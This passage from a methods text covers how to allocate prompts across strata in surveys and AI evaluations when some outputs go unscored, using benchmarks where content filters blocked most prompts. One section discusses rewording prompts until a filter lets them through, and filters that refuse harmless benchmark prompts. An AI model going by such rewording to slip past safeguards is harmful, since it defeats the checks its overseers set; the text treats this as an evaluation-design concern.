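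The two strata at the ends of the range show where the difference comes from. Under proportional allocation, the 109,214 young Army men get 4,269 invitations and are expected to return 81 answers, while the 14,619 Air Force officers aged 35 and over get 571 invitations and are expected to return about 242. The post-stratified estimate therefore has to give each young soldier's answer about 22 times the weight of an officer's. Inverse-response allocation removes that imbalance by sending 12,975 invitations, a quarter of the total, to the young Army men and 77 to the officers, with 245 and 33 answers expected. Under square-root allocation, the two groups get 8,309 and 235 invitations, with about 157 and 100 answers expected.

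Mendelson calculated these figures without running a second survey, using the 2016 response rates both to set the allocations and to judge them. The 25% is therefore what a designer would gain by knowing the response rates exactly in advance.

### Why the common rules tie

Proportional and inverse-response allocation both yield 2,865 effective respondents, the same tie as in the previous section. When the standard deviations are equal, proportional allocation multiplies each stratum's invitations under the optimal square-root allocation by √φ_h, and inverse-response allocation divides them by √φ_h, apart from a constant factor that keeps the total at 50,000.

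Mendelson has a general formula for what such a miss costs. If an allocation gives stratum h α_h times its optimal number of invitations and the total cost is unchanged, its variance divided by the optimal variance is

(Σ_h T_h α_h) × (Σ_h T_h ÷ α_h) ÷ (Σ_h T_h)², where T_h = W_h S_h √(c_h ÷ φ_h)

Replacing each α_h with its reciprocal only swaps the first two sums. The ratio is therefore the same for both rules, whatever the response rates and standard deviations, as long as every invitation costs the same. Mendelson proves that inverse-response allocation does better than ignoring the response rates if respondents cost more than nonrespondents. The proof's central inequality also holds when respondents cost less, but in that case ignoring the response rates does better.

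The same formula gives a limit on the gain from the square-root allocation. Let γ be the highest response rate divided by the lowest. With equal costs per invitation, the variance ratio for either common rule is at most (1 + √γ)² ÷ (4√γ), for any number of strata. The variance is therefore at most 3% above the optimum when γ is 2, 8% when γ is 3 and 37% when γ is 10. The ratio reaches the limit only if all the weight is in the strata with the highest and lowest rates. In the military survey γ was about 32, which is why the gain could be as large as 25%.

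Optimal allocation improves precision less when response rates are closer together. The Census Bureau panel described earlier sampled addresses likely to house Hispanic or non-White people at twice the rate of others. Eggleston extended Mendelson and Elliott's approach to panels, whose members answer repeated surveys, and computed optimal relative rates of 2.2 for Black, 2.3 for Hispanic and 1.6 for other non-White addresses. On the same budget, these rates would have reduced the average variance by only 1.83%, because doubling the rate was already close to optimal. That calculation gave the national average a weight of 0.6 and divided the rest between two broad ethnic groups. Across other choices of weights, Eggleston found improvements in average precision of 1.47% to 17.25%, so the gain depended on the survey's purpose as well as on response rates.

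### Four questions on voting

The 25% figure assumes equal standard deviations, but a survey built around one question could use that question's own. Mendelson repeated the exercise for four of them, this time estimating S_h from the answers in each stratum and including the correction for random numbers of respondents. The table gives the variances multiplied by 100,000:

| Share of personnel who | Neyman | Neyman, divided by response rates | Neyman, divided by square roots of response rates |
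|---|---|---|---|
| Had registered to vote | 1.60 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Lived 50 miles or more from their voting residence | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Had definitely voted | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Had used the agency's voting assistance | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.12 |

The common allocation rules give variances 21% to 26% higher than the optimal allocation does. Dividing by the response rates does slightly worse than leaving them out, because the two rules tie exactly only when the number of answers is fixed.

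The optimal allocation modestly reduces the standard error for the share registered to vote, from 0.40 to 0.36 percentage points. It adds no cost, since the designer mails the same number of letters to a different mix of people. The allocation is exactly optimal only if the final estimate uses the same strata as the sample design, and many surveys later adjust their weights for other characteristics.

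### Short refusals and long timeouts

Mendelson's chapter covers only surveys. The cost model still applies to an AI test, but the values of τ can be more extreme, because an unscored output may cost almost nothing, or it may cost more than a scored one.

It costs the evaluator almost nothing when a filter blocks a prompt before the model replies, or stops an agent at the third step of a long task. A run that finishes uses far more tokens, and a judge model or human expert then has to grade it. Here τ is large, c_h is nearly proportional to φ_h, and the optimal allocation approaches the Neyman allocation divided by the response rates.

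A timeout has the opposite effect, because the model may reason until it reaches its limit and return nothing, as happened 86 times in *GlobeBench*. If a typical answer uses a quarter of the limit and grading adds little, τ is about 0.25. Each unscored output then uses more of the budget than a scored one, so the evaluator should send fewer prompts to the strata that produce unscored outputs than under the square-root allocation.

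In the invented agent test, the response rates are 98% for office work, 80% for customer accounts and 40% for network security. The next table compares allocations at equal expected cost for three values of τ. At all three, Neyman allocation gives security 26% of the runs, and dividing that allocation by the response rates raises the share to 44%.

| Cost of a scored run ÷ cost of an unscored run (τ) | Optimal share of runs for security | Excess variance, Neyman | Excess variance, Neyman divided by response rates |
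|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (early block) | 43% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1 (equal cost) | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.25 (timeout) | 26% | 0.2% | 18% |

Dividing by the response rates is almost exactly right for early blocks, but with long timeouts the evaluator does best to ignore the response rates, at least in this example. If τ were lower still, security should get less than its Neyman share.

An evaluator can use the rule without estimating τ. The formula only requires c_h, the average amount spent per prompt in each stratum, which the evaluator can get from the bill for a small trial run or an earlier test. The same approach works when a filter blocks the security tasks early while the longest office tasks time out. Mendelson's general formula allows both costs to differ between strata.

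If a deadline or a cap on requests limits the test to 3,000 runs, every run counts equally toward that limit, so τ is 1 regardless of what the runs cost.

### The 3,000 agent runs

With the number of runs fixed, the square-root allocation depends only on the products W_h S_h ÷ √φ_h. For office work, customer accounts and security, these are 0.0704, 0.0487 and 0.0632, which add up to 0.1823. Dividing 3,000 runs in these proportions gives about 1,158, 802 and 1,041. The variance is 0.1823² ÷ 3,000, or 0.0000111, so the standard error is 0.33 percentage points.

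The table compares this allocation with the four from the previous section and one other. The first three rows use only the weights and response rates, and the last three also use the standard deviations.

| Allocation | Runs sent (office / accounts / security) | Scored outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,100 / 600 / 300 | 2,658 | 0.44 points |
| Proportional, divided by square roots of response rates | 1,948 / 616 / 436 | 2,576 | 0.39 points |
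| Proportional, divided by response rates | 1,764 / 618 / 618 | 2,470 | 0.36 points |
| Neyman | 1,364 / 853 / 783 | 2,332 | 0.34 points |
| Square-root | 1,158 / 802 / 1,041 | 2,192 | 0.33 points |
| Neyman, divided by response rates | 945 / 725 / 1,330 | 2,038 | 0.34 points |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing where the scores vary. Neyman allocation would need 1,759 runs to match the precision of 3,000 proportional ones, and the square-root allocation would need 1,692. Neyman allocation alone provides about 95% of the total reduction in variance between the first row and the fifth. Accounting for response rates as well adds a gain of 4%, out of a possible 5%, because the highest rate is only 2.45 times the lowest.

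In the second row, the evaluator uses the square root but assumes equal standard deviations. This does worse than dividing by the full response rates, which happens to send more runs to the stratum with the most variable scores. *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity* (Mendelson and Elliott) develops allocations for designers who don't know the standard deviations.

The rounded square-root allocation adds up to 3,001 because all three numbers rounded up. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes this as a general drawback of Neyman's formula, which doesn't produce whole numbers. Rounding can change the total and move the allocation slightly off the optimum. With strata this large, the evaluator can drop one run from any of them without a noticeable effect.

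A limited supply of test tasks can be a bigger obstacle. If the evaluator has only 900 security tasks and runs each one once, the formula allocates more runs to security than there are tasks. The usual remedy is to take all 900 and apply the same formula to the remaining 2,100 runs, which gives 1,241 for office work and 859 for customer accounts. If this exceeds the supply in another stratum, the evaluator repeats the step. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, prove that this procedure is optimal, and *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also contains a proof for strata that are too small. In this example the shortage hardly affects the standard error, which stays at 0.33 points.

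The square-root allocation is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about the response rates, which Mendelson thought likely but did not test. Suppose the evaluator expects 20% of security runs to yield a score, but the true rate is 40%. Neyman allocation divided by the response rates then assigns 1,843 runs to security, and its variance is 25% higher than with the correct rate. The square-root allocation assigns 1,287, and its variance rises by less than 3%.

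## A content filter that blocked 585 of 600 questions, and whether response rates can be known in advance

An evaluator's guess at a response rate can be wrong by much more than a factor of two. In results published in September 2026 for the EnigmaForge benchmark, Claude Fable 5 answered 393 of 600 prompts, while its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 14.

The allocation formulas all take the response rate as an input. The evaluator could estimate it from an earlier version of the model, the developer's own figures, results from other tests, a cheaper stand-in model or a small trial run.

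### Puzzles without a question

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tests whether models can find a problem that nobody has pointed out to them. In one example, the model gets ten fragments of a shipping record, including a receipt and a photograph, plus two notes that mention Shakespeare and penicillin. The fragments contain a logic puzzle about which name or number belongs to each crate mark, tag and invoice. The model has to notice the puzzle, solve it and take the action that the record's rules require. A program generates the puzzles and proves that each has exactly one solution, so an evaluator can make as many as the budget allows.

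The 600 prompts come from 120 families of puzzles and appear in three conditions. In one, the prompt states the question. In another, it leaves the question out. In the third, the formal condition, it states the puzzle's variables and constraints directly. Eisner ran 25 models and published these counts for ten of them:

| Model | Blocked by filter | Connection failures | Invalid | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
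| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 1 | 393 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 35 | 424 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0 | 16 | 445 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 0 | 443 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 0 | 550 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 36 | 7 | 563 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0 | 34 | 23 | 565 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 597 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 600 |

The answered outputs include the invalid ones. Qwen, for example, has 600 answers, 15 of which are invalid. The other three columns account for all but five of the 6,000 prompts. According to its caption, the table includes only models with refusal or failure rates above 10%, but five of the ten are below that. Some of the performance figures also conflict. GPT-6 Sol's reported success rate on prompts without a question is 95% to 98% at every level of difficulty, but 75% overall. The response counts don't conflict, and they match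 the number of answers in the paper's main results.

On the 14 prompts that got through the filter, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts, and several of those puzzles were among the hardest. The published example asks for nothing dangerous. Eisner concludes that the filter was reacting to the text of the prompts, but does not identify which words or patterns triggered it.

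An evaluator who looks only at the overall response rate can also miss a stratum with no answers at all. Claude Opus 5 answered 71% of the prompts, but it refused all 120 in the formal condition. Of the other 480 prompts, 56 were blocked, a response rate of 88%. Inverse-response allocation would divide by zero in the formal stratum, because no number of prompts is expected to produce an answer there.

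Connection failures can also depend on the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's connections failed most often at the highest difficulty level, where its success on prompts without a question also fell sharply.

### The previous version as a forecast

Suppose an evaluator wants 400 answers from Fable 5.1 and has only the results for Fable 5. The older model answered 393 of 600 prompts, or 65.5%, so the evaluator sends 611 prompts (400 ÷ 0.655). But Fable 5.1 answers only 14 of 600, or 2.3%, so the evaluator gets about 14 answers. Getting 400 would take more than 17,000 prompts.

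Eisner's results allow the same check for seven other pairs of models. In each row, the evaluator plans for 400 answers from the later version, using the response rate of the earlier one:

| Earlier and later version | Answered, of 600 | Prompts sent | Answers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 600, 600 | 400 | 400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 600, 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 600, 600 | 400 | 400 |
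| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 600, 598 | 400 | 399 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 565, 596 | 425 | 422 |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | 599, 443 | 401 | 296 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 424, 591 | 567 | 558 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 393, 14 | 611 | 14 |

The forecast is accurate in the first four rows, but the evaluator hardly needed it there because both versions answered almost everything. The largest errors are in the two Claude pairs, where the newer Opus model answered far more prompts than its predecessor and the newer Fable model answered far fewer. Kimi K3's shortfall came from connection failures, which can depend on how busy the provider's servers are on a given day.

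### Refusals in nine languages

Most response rates are much less extreme. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in nine languages, counts explicit refusals to open-ended questions, using 400 responses per language from each of four models. A response counted as a refusal only if the model declined and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o never refused in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese. It refused 0.25% of the questions in Chinese and in Thai, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The other three models, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gave a total of three refusals in 10,800 responses.

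An evaluator who forecast GPT-4o's Zulu refusals from its English results would expect none and get eight in 400 prompts. The error hardly matters, because getting 400 answers in Zulu takes about 408 prompts instead of 400. With response rates between 98% and 100%, the choice among proportional, inverse-response and square-root allocation also makes almost no difference. The 2% refusal rate is uncertain, since eight refusals in 400 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.9% and 3.9%.

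### The developer's average and results from other tests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. An evaluator who wanted 400 answers and planned for a 95% response rate would send 421 EnigmaForge prompts but receive only about 276 answers. The company's figure describes ordinary users, most of whom presumably don't send hundreds of variations on the same kind of text.

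Other people's test results are more specific, but they vary just as much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the experiences of several organisations that tried to test Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives figures for the newer model from a company that runs models on many benchmarks. Some of these evaluators had blocked requests sent to a weaker Claude model, so the table counts tasks that the tested model refused or did not complete on its own:

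| Model | Test | Tasks refused, blocked or passed to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Fable 5 | EnigmaForge | 34% |
| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9% (23 of 267) |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 74% (195 of 262) |
| Fable 5.1 | EnigmaForge | 98% (585 of 600) |

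The topic of a test is a limited guide to how often a model will refuse. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a high rate of refusals on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Yet the security company Endor Labs gave the same model 200 coding tasks related to security and saw no refusals. Its tasks tested whether the model could write safe code, which may be unlikely to trigger a filter designed to stop attacks.

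The response rate can also change while the model keeps its name. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). On August 7, it replaced the biology filter with a retrained one, which diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. The cybersecurity filter had become stricter a few weeks earlier. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

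Suppose the old filter blocked 80% of an evaluator's biology prompts in July. If the August change cut those blocks by 85%, the new filter would block 12%, and the response rate would rise from 20% to 88%. An evaluator who had budgeted 1,500 prompts to get 300 scored outputs would get 1,320 instead. For coding prompts, a response rate measured in June would have been too high an estimate by July.

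### A stand-in model

Liu and colleagues found, in the active testing study described earlier, that a cheaper model can supply the standard deviations for the allocation formula. Active testing means choosing which questions to grade so that a few grades give a good estimate for the whole set.

To separate the benefit of the allocation from the benefit of the strata, Liu and colleagues kept the strata fixed and compared five ways to divide the budget. They used a small Qwen model as the stand-in for a larger one on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 exam questions on academic subjects. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated score as a percentage of the error from picking questions at random:

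| Allocation | 50 questions | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number per stratum | 95.0 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
| Proportional | 92.6 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| Proportional to square root of stratum size | 89.3 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Based on stand-in model | 85.7 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| Based on true standard deviations | 84.3 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 82.8 |

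On average, the stand-in model brought the error within a point of what the true standard deviations would give. The individual columns are noisier: with 100 questions, the stand-in's allocation appears to beat the one based on the true values, even though the latter should be the best possible for those strata. Each figure comes from 3,000 simulated tests, so chance alone can produce differences of a few points.

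Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation to guard against overconfidence. Otherwise, if the stand-in gave the same answer all ten times to every question in a stratum, the estimated standard deviation there would be zero, and a pure Neyman allocation would give that stratum nothing. The exact value matters little between 0.5 and 1, where average errors ranged from 83.7% to 84.0%. A value of 5, which makes the allocation nearly proportional, raised the error to 87.6%.

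The method deals with the variance of the scores and doesn't predict whether the tested model will answer. EnigmaForge shows why a stand-in model would be unreliable for predicting that. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, answered all 600 prompts, so using it as a stand-in for Fable 5.1 would have suggested a response rate of 100%. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have suggested 74%. Anthropic's filters are separate AI systems that the company adds to particular models, so one model's answers give little information about the filter on another.

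### What 30 prompts can show

The remaining source is a pilot, a small trial run on the model itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends pilots in its July 2026 guidance, though mainly to catch bugs. It advises evaluators to start with small runs on subsets of the data, check that the logs are complete and the results plausible, and alternate between small debugging runs and larger validation runs before the full test.

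Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, build a pilot into the allocation itself. Their system tests 304 models on a pool of 207,843 mostly Chinese-language items, in two stages:

1. For each model, the system tests 5% of the items in every stratum and uses the results to estimate the standard deviation S_h.
2. It divides the remaining budget in proportion to W_h S_h ÷ √c_h, where c_h is the cost of an item. It stops testing a stratum when the confidence interval for that stratum's score is narrow enough.

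Fang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the cost of testing all 304 models from $69,000 to $20,700. They also ran every item on 50 of the models, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.96 with the two-stage method's ranking.

Their formula has no term for response rates, but an evaluator can measure them from the pilot without sending extra prompts. The evaluator divides the number of scored outputs in each stratum by the number of prompts sent, then inserts the result in Mendelson's formula.

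How well this works depends on the size of the pilot. ReLE has 22 main strata with an average of about 9,400 items, so a 5% pilot has around 470 items per stratum. In EnigmaForge, a 5% pilot of the whole test has 30 prompts. If each prompt has a 2.3% chance of an answer, there is a (1 − 14/600)^30, or 49%, chance that all 30 go unanswered. In that case the estimated response rate is zero, and the evaluator can't calculate how many prompts to send.

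The other outcomes aren't much better. The pilot has a 35% chance of getting exactly one answer, which gives an estimated response rate of 3.3%. The evaluator would then send 12,000 prompts to get 400 answers and receive about 280. With two answers, which happens 12% of the time, the evaluator would send 6,000 prompts and receive about 140 answers. The pilot would need about 670 prompts, more than the entire benchmark, to reduce the standard error of the response rate to a quarter of the rate.

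Yet the same 30 prompts are more than enough to rule out the 65.5% response rate forecast from Fable 5. At that rate, the chance of two or fewer answers is less than one in a billion. Even five prompts would be informative, because the older model's filter would block all five only about once in 200 tries. An evaluator who ran the 30-prompt pilot could not tell whether the true rate was 1% or 6%, but would have enough evidence to decide against sending the 611 prompts.

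Pilots are more useful when response rates are moderate. In the invented agent test, 40% of network security runs yield a score. A pilot of 30 such runs has a 96% chance of producing between 7 and 17 scored outputs, for an estimated response rate between 23% and 57%. Even if the evaluator uses 23% or 57% in the square-root allocation, the variance is less than 2% above the optimum, provided the other inputs are known.

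The total number of scored outputs is harder to control. An evaluator who wants 300 from the security stratum would send about 1,290 runs based on the lower estimate of the response rate and get 514 scored outputs. Based on the higher estimate, they would send about 530 runs and get 212.

The pilot has to cover every stratum. For Opus 5, a 5% pilot would include six prompts in the formal condition, and the filter would block all six. That result is still compatible with a response rate as high as 39%, so the evaluator should send more formal prompts before giving up on the stratum.

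### Pilots that find no failures

A pilot also produces scores, which can be used to estimate the failure rates. Putting those estimates into Neyman's formula as if they were the true values is called a plug-in rule, and it is unreliable when the pilot is small.

Suppose the evaluator does 30 pilot runs in each stratum of the invented agent test. Office work has a true failure rate of 1%, so there is about a 75% chance that the pilot finds no failures there. If it finds none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the plug-in rule allocates no further runs to office work, which makes up 70% of the tasks. For customer accounts, where the true failure rate is 5%, the chance that the pilot finds no failures is 29%.

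Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much of a disadvantage this is. They treat each task in a benchmark as a stratum and run it several times, because a model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. They collected 1,024 responses from six models to each of 1,418 problems, enough to estimate the true pass rates closely. They then simulated tests in which a short pilot determines how many further runs each task gets.

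With an average of eight runs per task, an allocation based on the true pass rates had 40.7% of the variance of an equal allocation. The plug-in rule had 94.3% of that variance, even with settings that Shen and colleagues chose in hindsight to favor it. Tasks that the model passed or failed every time in the pilot usually got only one more run. Longer pilots reduce this problem but leave fewer runs to allocate, and with 64 runs per task the plug-in rule still had 91.5% of the variance of an equal allocation.

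Their own method assumes that the pass rates of all tasks come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the whole pilot. A task with four passes in four attempts then gets a small positive variance that depends on the results of the other tasks. With eight runs per task, this method had 87.2% of the variance of an equal allocation, and with 64 it had 66.4%. Most of the improvement over the plug-in rule came from never estimating a variance of zero. A simpler version that also does this, but treats each task separately, reached 89.6% and 67.0%.

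An evaluator with three strata can get a similar effect by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe output to each pilot. If 29 office runs produce no failures, the estimated failure rate becomes 1/31, or 3.2%, and the estimated standard deviation becomes 0.18. This is nearly twice the true standard deviation of 0.10, but it causes a much smaller error than sending no runs.

### Adjusting the plan by responses or by failures

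An evaluator can also keep adjusting the allocation during the test, but this can bias the failure rate if the adjustments depend on the failures observed so far.

The evaluator collects 20 scored outputs from the customer accounts stratum, where the true failure rate is 5%, and stops if none of them is a failure. Otherwise, the evaluator collects 180 more and computes the failure rate from all 200. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 contain no failures, in which case the estimate stays at zero because no further outputs are collected to correct it. When the first 20 contain too many failures, the next 180 dilute them. The average estimate is therefore 3.4% instead of 5%.

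In general, let k₁ be the number of scored outputs in the pilot, f₁ their observed failure rate and k₂ the number of scored outputs added later. If q is the true failure rate, the pooled estimate has an expected value of

q + Cov(k₁ ÷ (k₁ + k₂), f₁)

The fraction is the pilot's share of the final data. If testers add more runs when they observe more failures, that share falls as f₁ rises, so the covariance is negative. The test then understates the failure rate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

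The evaluator can avoid this by adjusting the allocation only on response counts, sending more prompts to strata where too few pilot prompts yielded a score. Within a stratum, the number of scored outputs gives no information about whether those outputs were failures, so the covariance is zero. This holds even when outputs are missing not at random. In that case the failure rate among scored outputs is already wrong, but adjusting the allocation doesn't increase the error.

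An evaluator who still wants to use the observed failures can use a method from Shen and colleagues. It computes one estimate from the pilot and another from fresh runs, then averages the two with weights chosen before the test begins. The combined estimate is correct on average, whatever the pilot showed, as long as every stratum has at least one fresh result. Shen and colleagues assume that each run ends in a pass or a fail, so their method guarantees each task only one fresh run. In a stratum with a 2.3% response rate, one fresh run would nearly always produce no score.

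An evaluator who counts responses during the test hardly needs to forecast the response rate. They can send prompts in batches, count the scored outputs in each stratum after every batch, and continue until each stratum has its planned number or reaches a limit on prompts. For Fable 5.1, a limit of 60 prompts would have ended the attempt after one or two answers.

When many runs are in progress at once, the evaluator should fill the quota in the order the runs started. Shen and colleagues have a similar rule, because taking whichever runs finish first favours short ones, and a run's length may be related to its result. The evaluator should also record the date of every batch, because if the provider changes its filter partway through, as Anthropic did in August, the early and late batches come from different systems.

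### When a stratum stays blocked

If the pilot finds a stratum where almost nothing gets through, the evaluator can try rewording the prompts. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators may do this when the aim is to measure the most a model can do, and they should document each change and its effect. They should also try out new wording on items that are not in the final results. As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five items for first experiments, then 70% to 80% of the remaining data for tuning the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final test. These shares suit a large benchmark, but in a stratum of 120 prompts they would leave only 24 to 36 for the final test.

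The Network knows of no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals and recommends analysing the logs to limit their effects. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes agents and tests of refusal behaviour, so it doesn't address safety tests in which rewording the prompt could change the behaviour being tested. If an evaluator makes a request sound more innocent until the filter lets it through, the test may no longer measure how the model responds to a suspicious request.

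The evaluator can also ask the provider for less restricted access. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists a more permissive filter for biology. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score obtained without the filter describes a version of the model that the public can't use. If the failure rate is meant to describe the public version, the evaluator should report results from special access separately and not use them to fill in missing results for blocked questions.

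## Capability scores under different rules for missing answers

Some prompts in a test usually end without a score, and the result then depends on how the evaluator treats them. Wang (2026) compared four treatments in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of whether language models know their own limits, by estimating how much a safeguard reduced one type of failure. Dropping the missing outputs gave a reduction of 72.9%, as did reweighting the scored outputs. Counting missing outputs as failures gave 55.5%, and allowing them to differ from the scored ones gave a range from 12.3% to 77.8%.

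### A safeguard that overrules the model

Wang gave 16 models questions from eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social judgement. A domain counts as weak for a model if accuracy there is below the model's median.

The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. On each part, the model could answer alone, use a tool or hand the question over. A "confident failure" is a wrong answer that the model gives on its own in one of its weak domains. Handing over a question never counts as a failure.

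Wang ran the tasks under four conditions. With no information about their own strengths, the models failed on 60.0% of the parts from weak domains. When Wang showed them their scores from the first stage, the rate was 60.5%. Adding an instruction to act on those scores lowered it to 51.4%. In the last condition, outside software used the scores to decide which questions the model could answer, and the rate fell to 14.3%, which is 76% lower than in the first condition.

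The measure favours the software because the software keeps the model from answering many questions it could get wrong. The people and tools that receive those questions can also get them wrong. In a sample of 540 parts that the software handed over, they answered 50.2% correctly. At that accuracy, the share of parts that ended with a correct answer rose from 37% to 47%, a much smaller improvement than the fall in confident failures suggests.

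### Whether the missing outputs are a random sample

In the data that Wang used to compare the treatments, 28.02% of the parts had no output because a call to the model's API (the interface through which a program sends it prompts) had failed. The paper gives lower figures elsewhere. In its description of the data set, 3–4% of the records for the included models carry a failure flag. It also reports 39,150 valid trials out of 46,914, a loss of 16.5%, but those counts include two models that Wang excluded from the study, one of which had failed on every call. Rate limits are a plausible cause of the failures, because most of the models ran on the free tier of NVIDIA's hosting service and the program made 32 calls at a time in the main experiment.

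Wang tested whether the outputs were missing completely at random, meaning that every output had the same chance of going missing. Wang compared missing rates across models, domains, difficulty levels and other recorded features, and used logistic regression to see whether those features predicted which outputs were missing. They did, so Wang rejected the assumption.

Such a test can detect that, say, 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones have no output, but not whether outputs are missing at random within each group, because that depends on the missing answers.

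Wang therefore reported the effect of the safeguard under several assumptions:

| Treatment of missing outputs | Failure rate without safeguard | Failure rate with safeguard | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Missing as incorrect | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Bounds | not given | not given | 12.3% to 77.8% |

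A fall from 64.5% to 18.9% is a 70.7% reduction. The table's figure of 72.9% is probably the average of each model's percentage reduction. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the first three rows (73.5%, 55.9% and 73.5%), and the 76% reduction comes from another selection of the data.

### Counting missing outputs as failures

An invented example shows how much results can differ under different rules for missing answers. Each condition has 1,000 parts, and 200 of them have no output. Among the 800 scored parts, there are 480 failures without the safeguard and 160 with it.

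| Treatment of the missing parts | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 480/800 = 60% | 160/800 = 20% | 67% |
| Count all as failures | 680/1,000 = 68% | 360/1,000 = 36% | 47% |
| Count as failures only with the safeguard | 480/1,000 = 48% | 360/1,000 = 36% | 25% |
| Count as failures only without the safeguard | 680/1,000 = 68% | 160/1,000 = 16% | 76% |

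Counting all missing parts as failures adds 200 failures to each condition. This has little effect on the higher failure rate but nearly doubles the lower one, so the safeguard looks less effective.

Wang calls this treatment conservative, which is true for a single failure rate because no other treatment gives a higher one. In a comparison, however, it can overstate how much a safeguard reduces failures. In the example, the reduction would be 25% instead of 47% in the worst case, where the missing parts would have been failures only with the safeguard switched on.

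Counting failed API calls as confident wrong answers is also hard to justify. With the safeguard on, the software would probably have handed over many of the questions with missing answers, so those questions could not have counted as failures.

### Why reweighting changed almost nothing

Inverse-probability weighting uses only the scored outputs and gives more weight to those that were less likely to get a score. If half the outputs of some type are missing, each remaining one counts twice. The evaluator estimates the probability of getting a score from recorded features, such as the domain and difficulty of the question.

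In the agent test with 3,000 runs, the only feature is the stratum. The evaluator divides the failures observed in each stratum by that stratum's response rate. This gives 20.6 ÷ 0.98 = 21 failures in office work, 24 ÷ 0.80 = 30 on customer accounts, and 24 ÷ 0.40 = 60 in network security. The total is 111 failures in 3,000 runs, or 3.70%, the same as the post-stratified estimate. With many features, some combinations have too few outputs to form a stratum, and a regression can estimate the response probabilities instead.

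Like post-stratification, weighting changes the result only if the features that predict a missing score also predict failure. They do in the agent test, where weighting raises the failure rate from the complete-case 2.58% to 3.70%. But if a test has 500 easy questions with a 90% response rate and 500 hard ones with a 50% response rate, and the model fails on 60% of each group, the failure rate among scored outputs is 60% with or without weights.

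In MIRROR, weighting changed the failure rate from 64.50% to 64.63% without the safeguard and from 18.90% to 18.89% with it. The recorded features did predict which outputs were missing, so they must have had little connection with failure once Wang had averaged the results. The averaging itself is one likely reason, because the rates appear to be means over models, in which a model that lost half its outputs counts as much as one that lost none. Such an average already corrects for differences in response rates between models, so the weights correct only for differences within each model.

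Agreement between complete-case analysis and weighting doesn't rule out bias from features that Wang did not record. For example, a call may be more likely to time out when the model writes a long reply, and questions that need long replies may be harder. The weights can't include reply length, because it is unknown for replies that never arrived.

### What the results allow without assumptions

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the missing outputs. The evaluator computes the result twice, once giving every missing output the best possible score and once giving each the worst. For a comparison, the extremes are 25% and 76%, shown in the last two rows of the invented table.

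Wang's range of 12.3% to 77.8% is not a full worst case. The paper labels it "moderate" and gives a parameter α = 0.5, which the appendix reporting the range does not define. The range is still nearly as wide as the full worst-case range, which would be 10% to 82%, computed from the average failure rates, if 28% of outputs were missing in both conditions. The published range implies that the safeguard reduces confident failures, but it barely narrows down the size of the reduction.

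In the agent test, marking all 342 unscored runs as safe gives a lower bound of 2.29% on the failure rate, and marking them all as failures gives an upper bound of 410.6 ÷ 3,000 = 13.69%. The post-stratified estimate of 3.70% is near the lower bound because it assumes that most unscored runs would have been safe, as most scored runs were.

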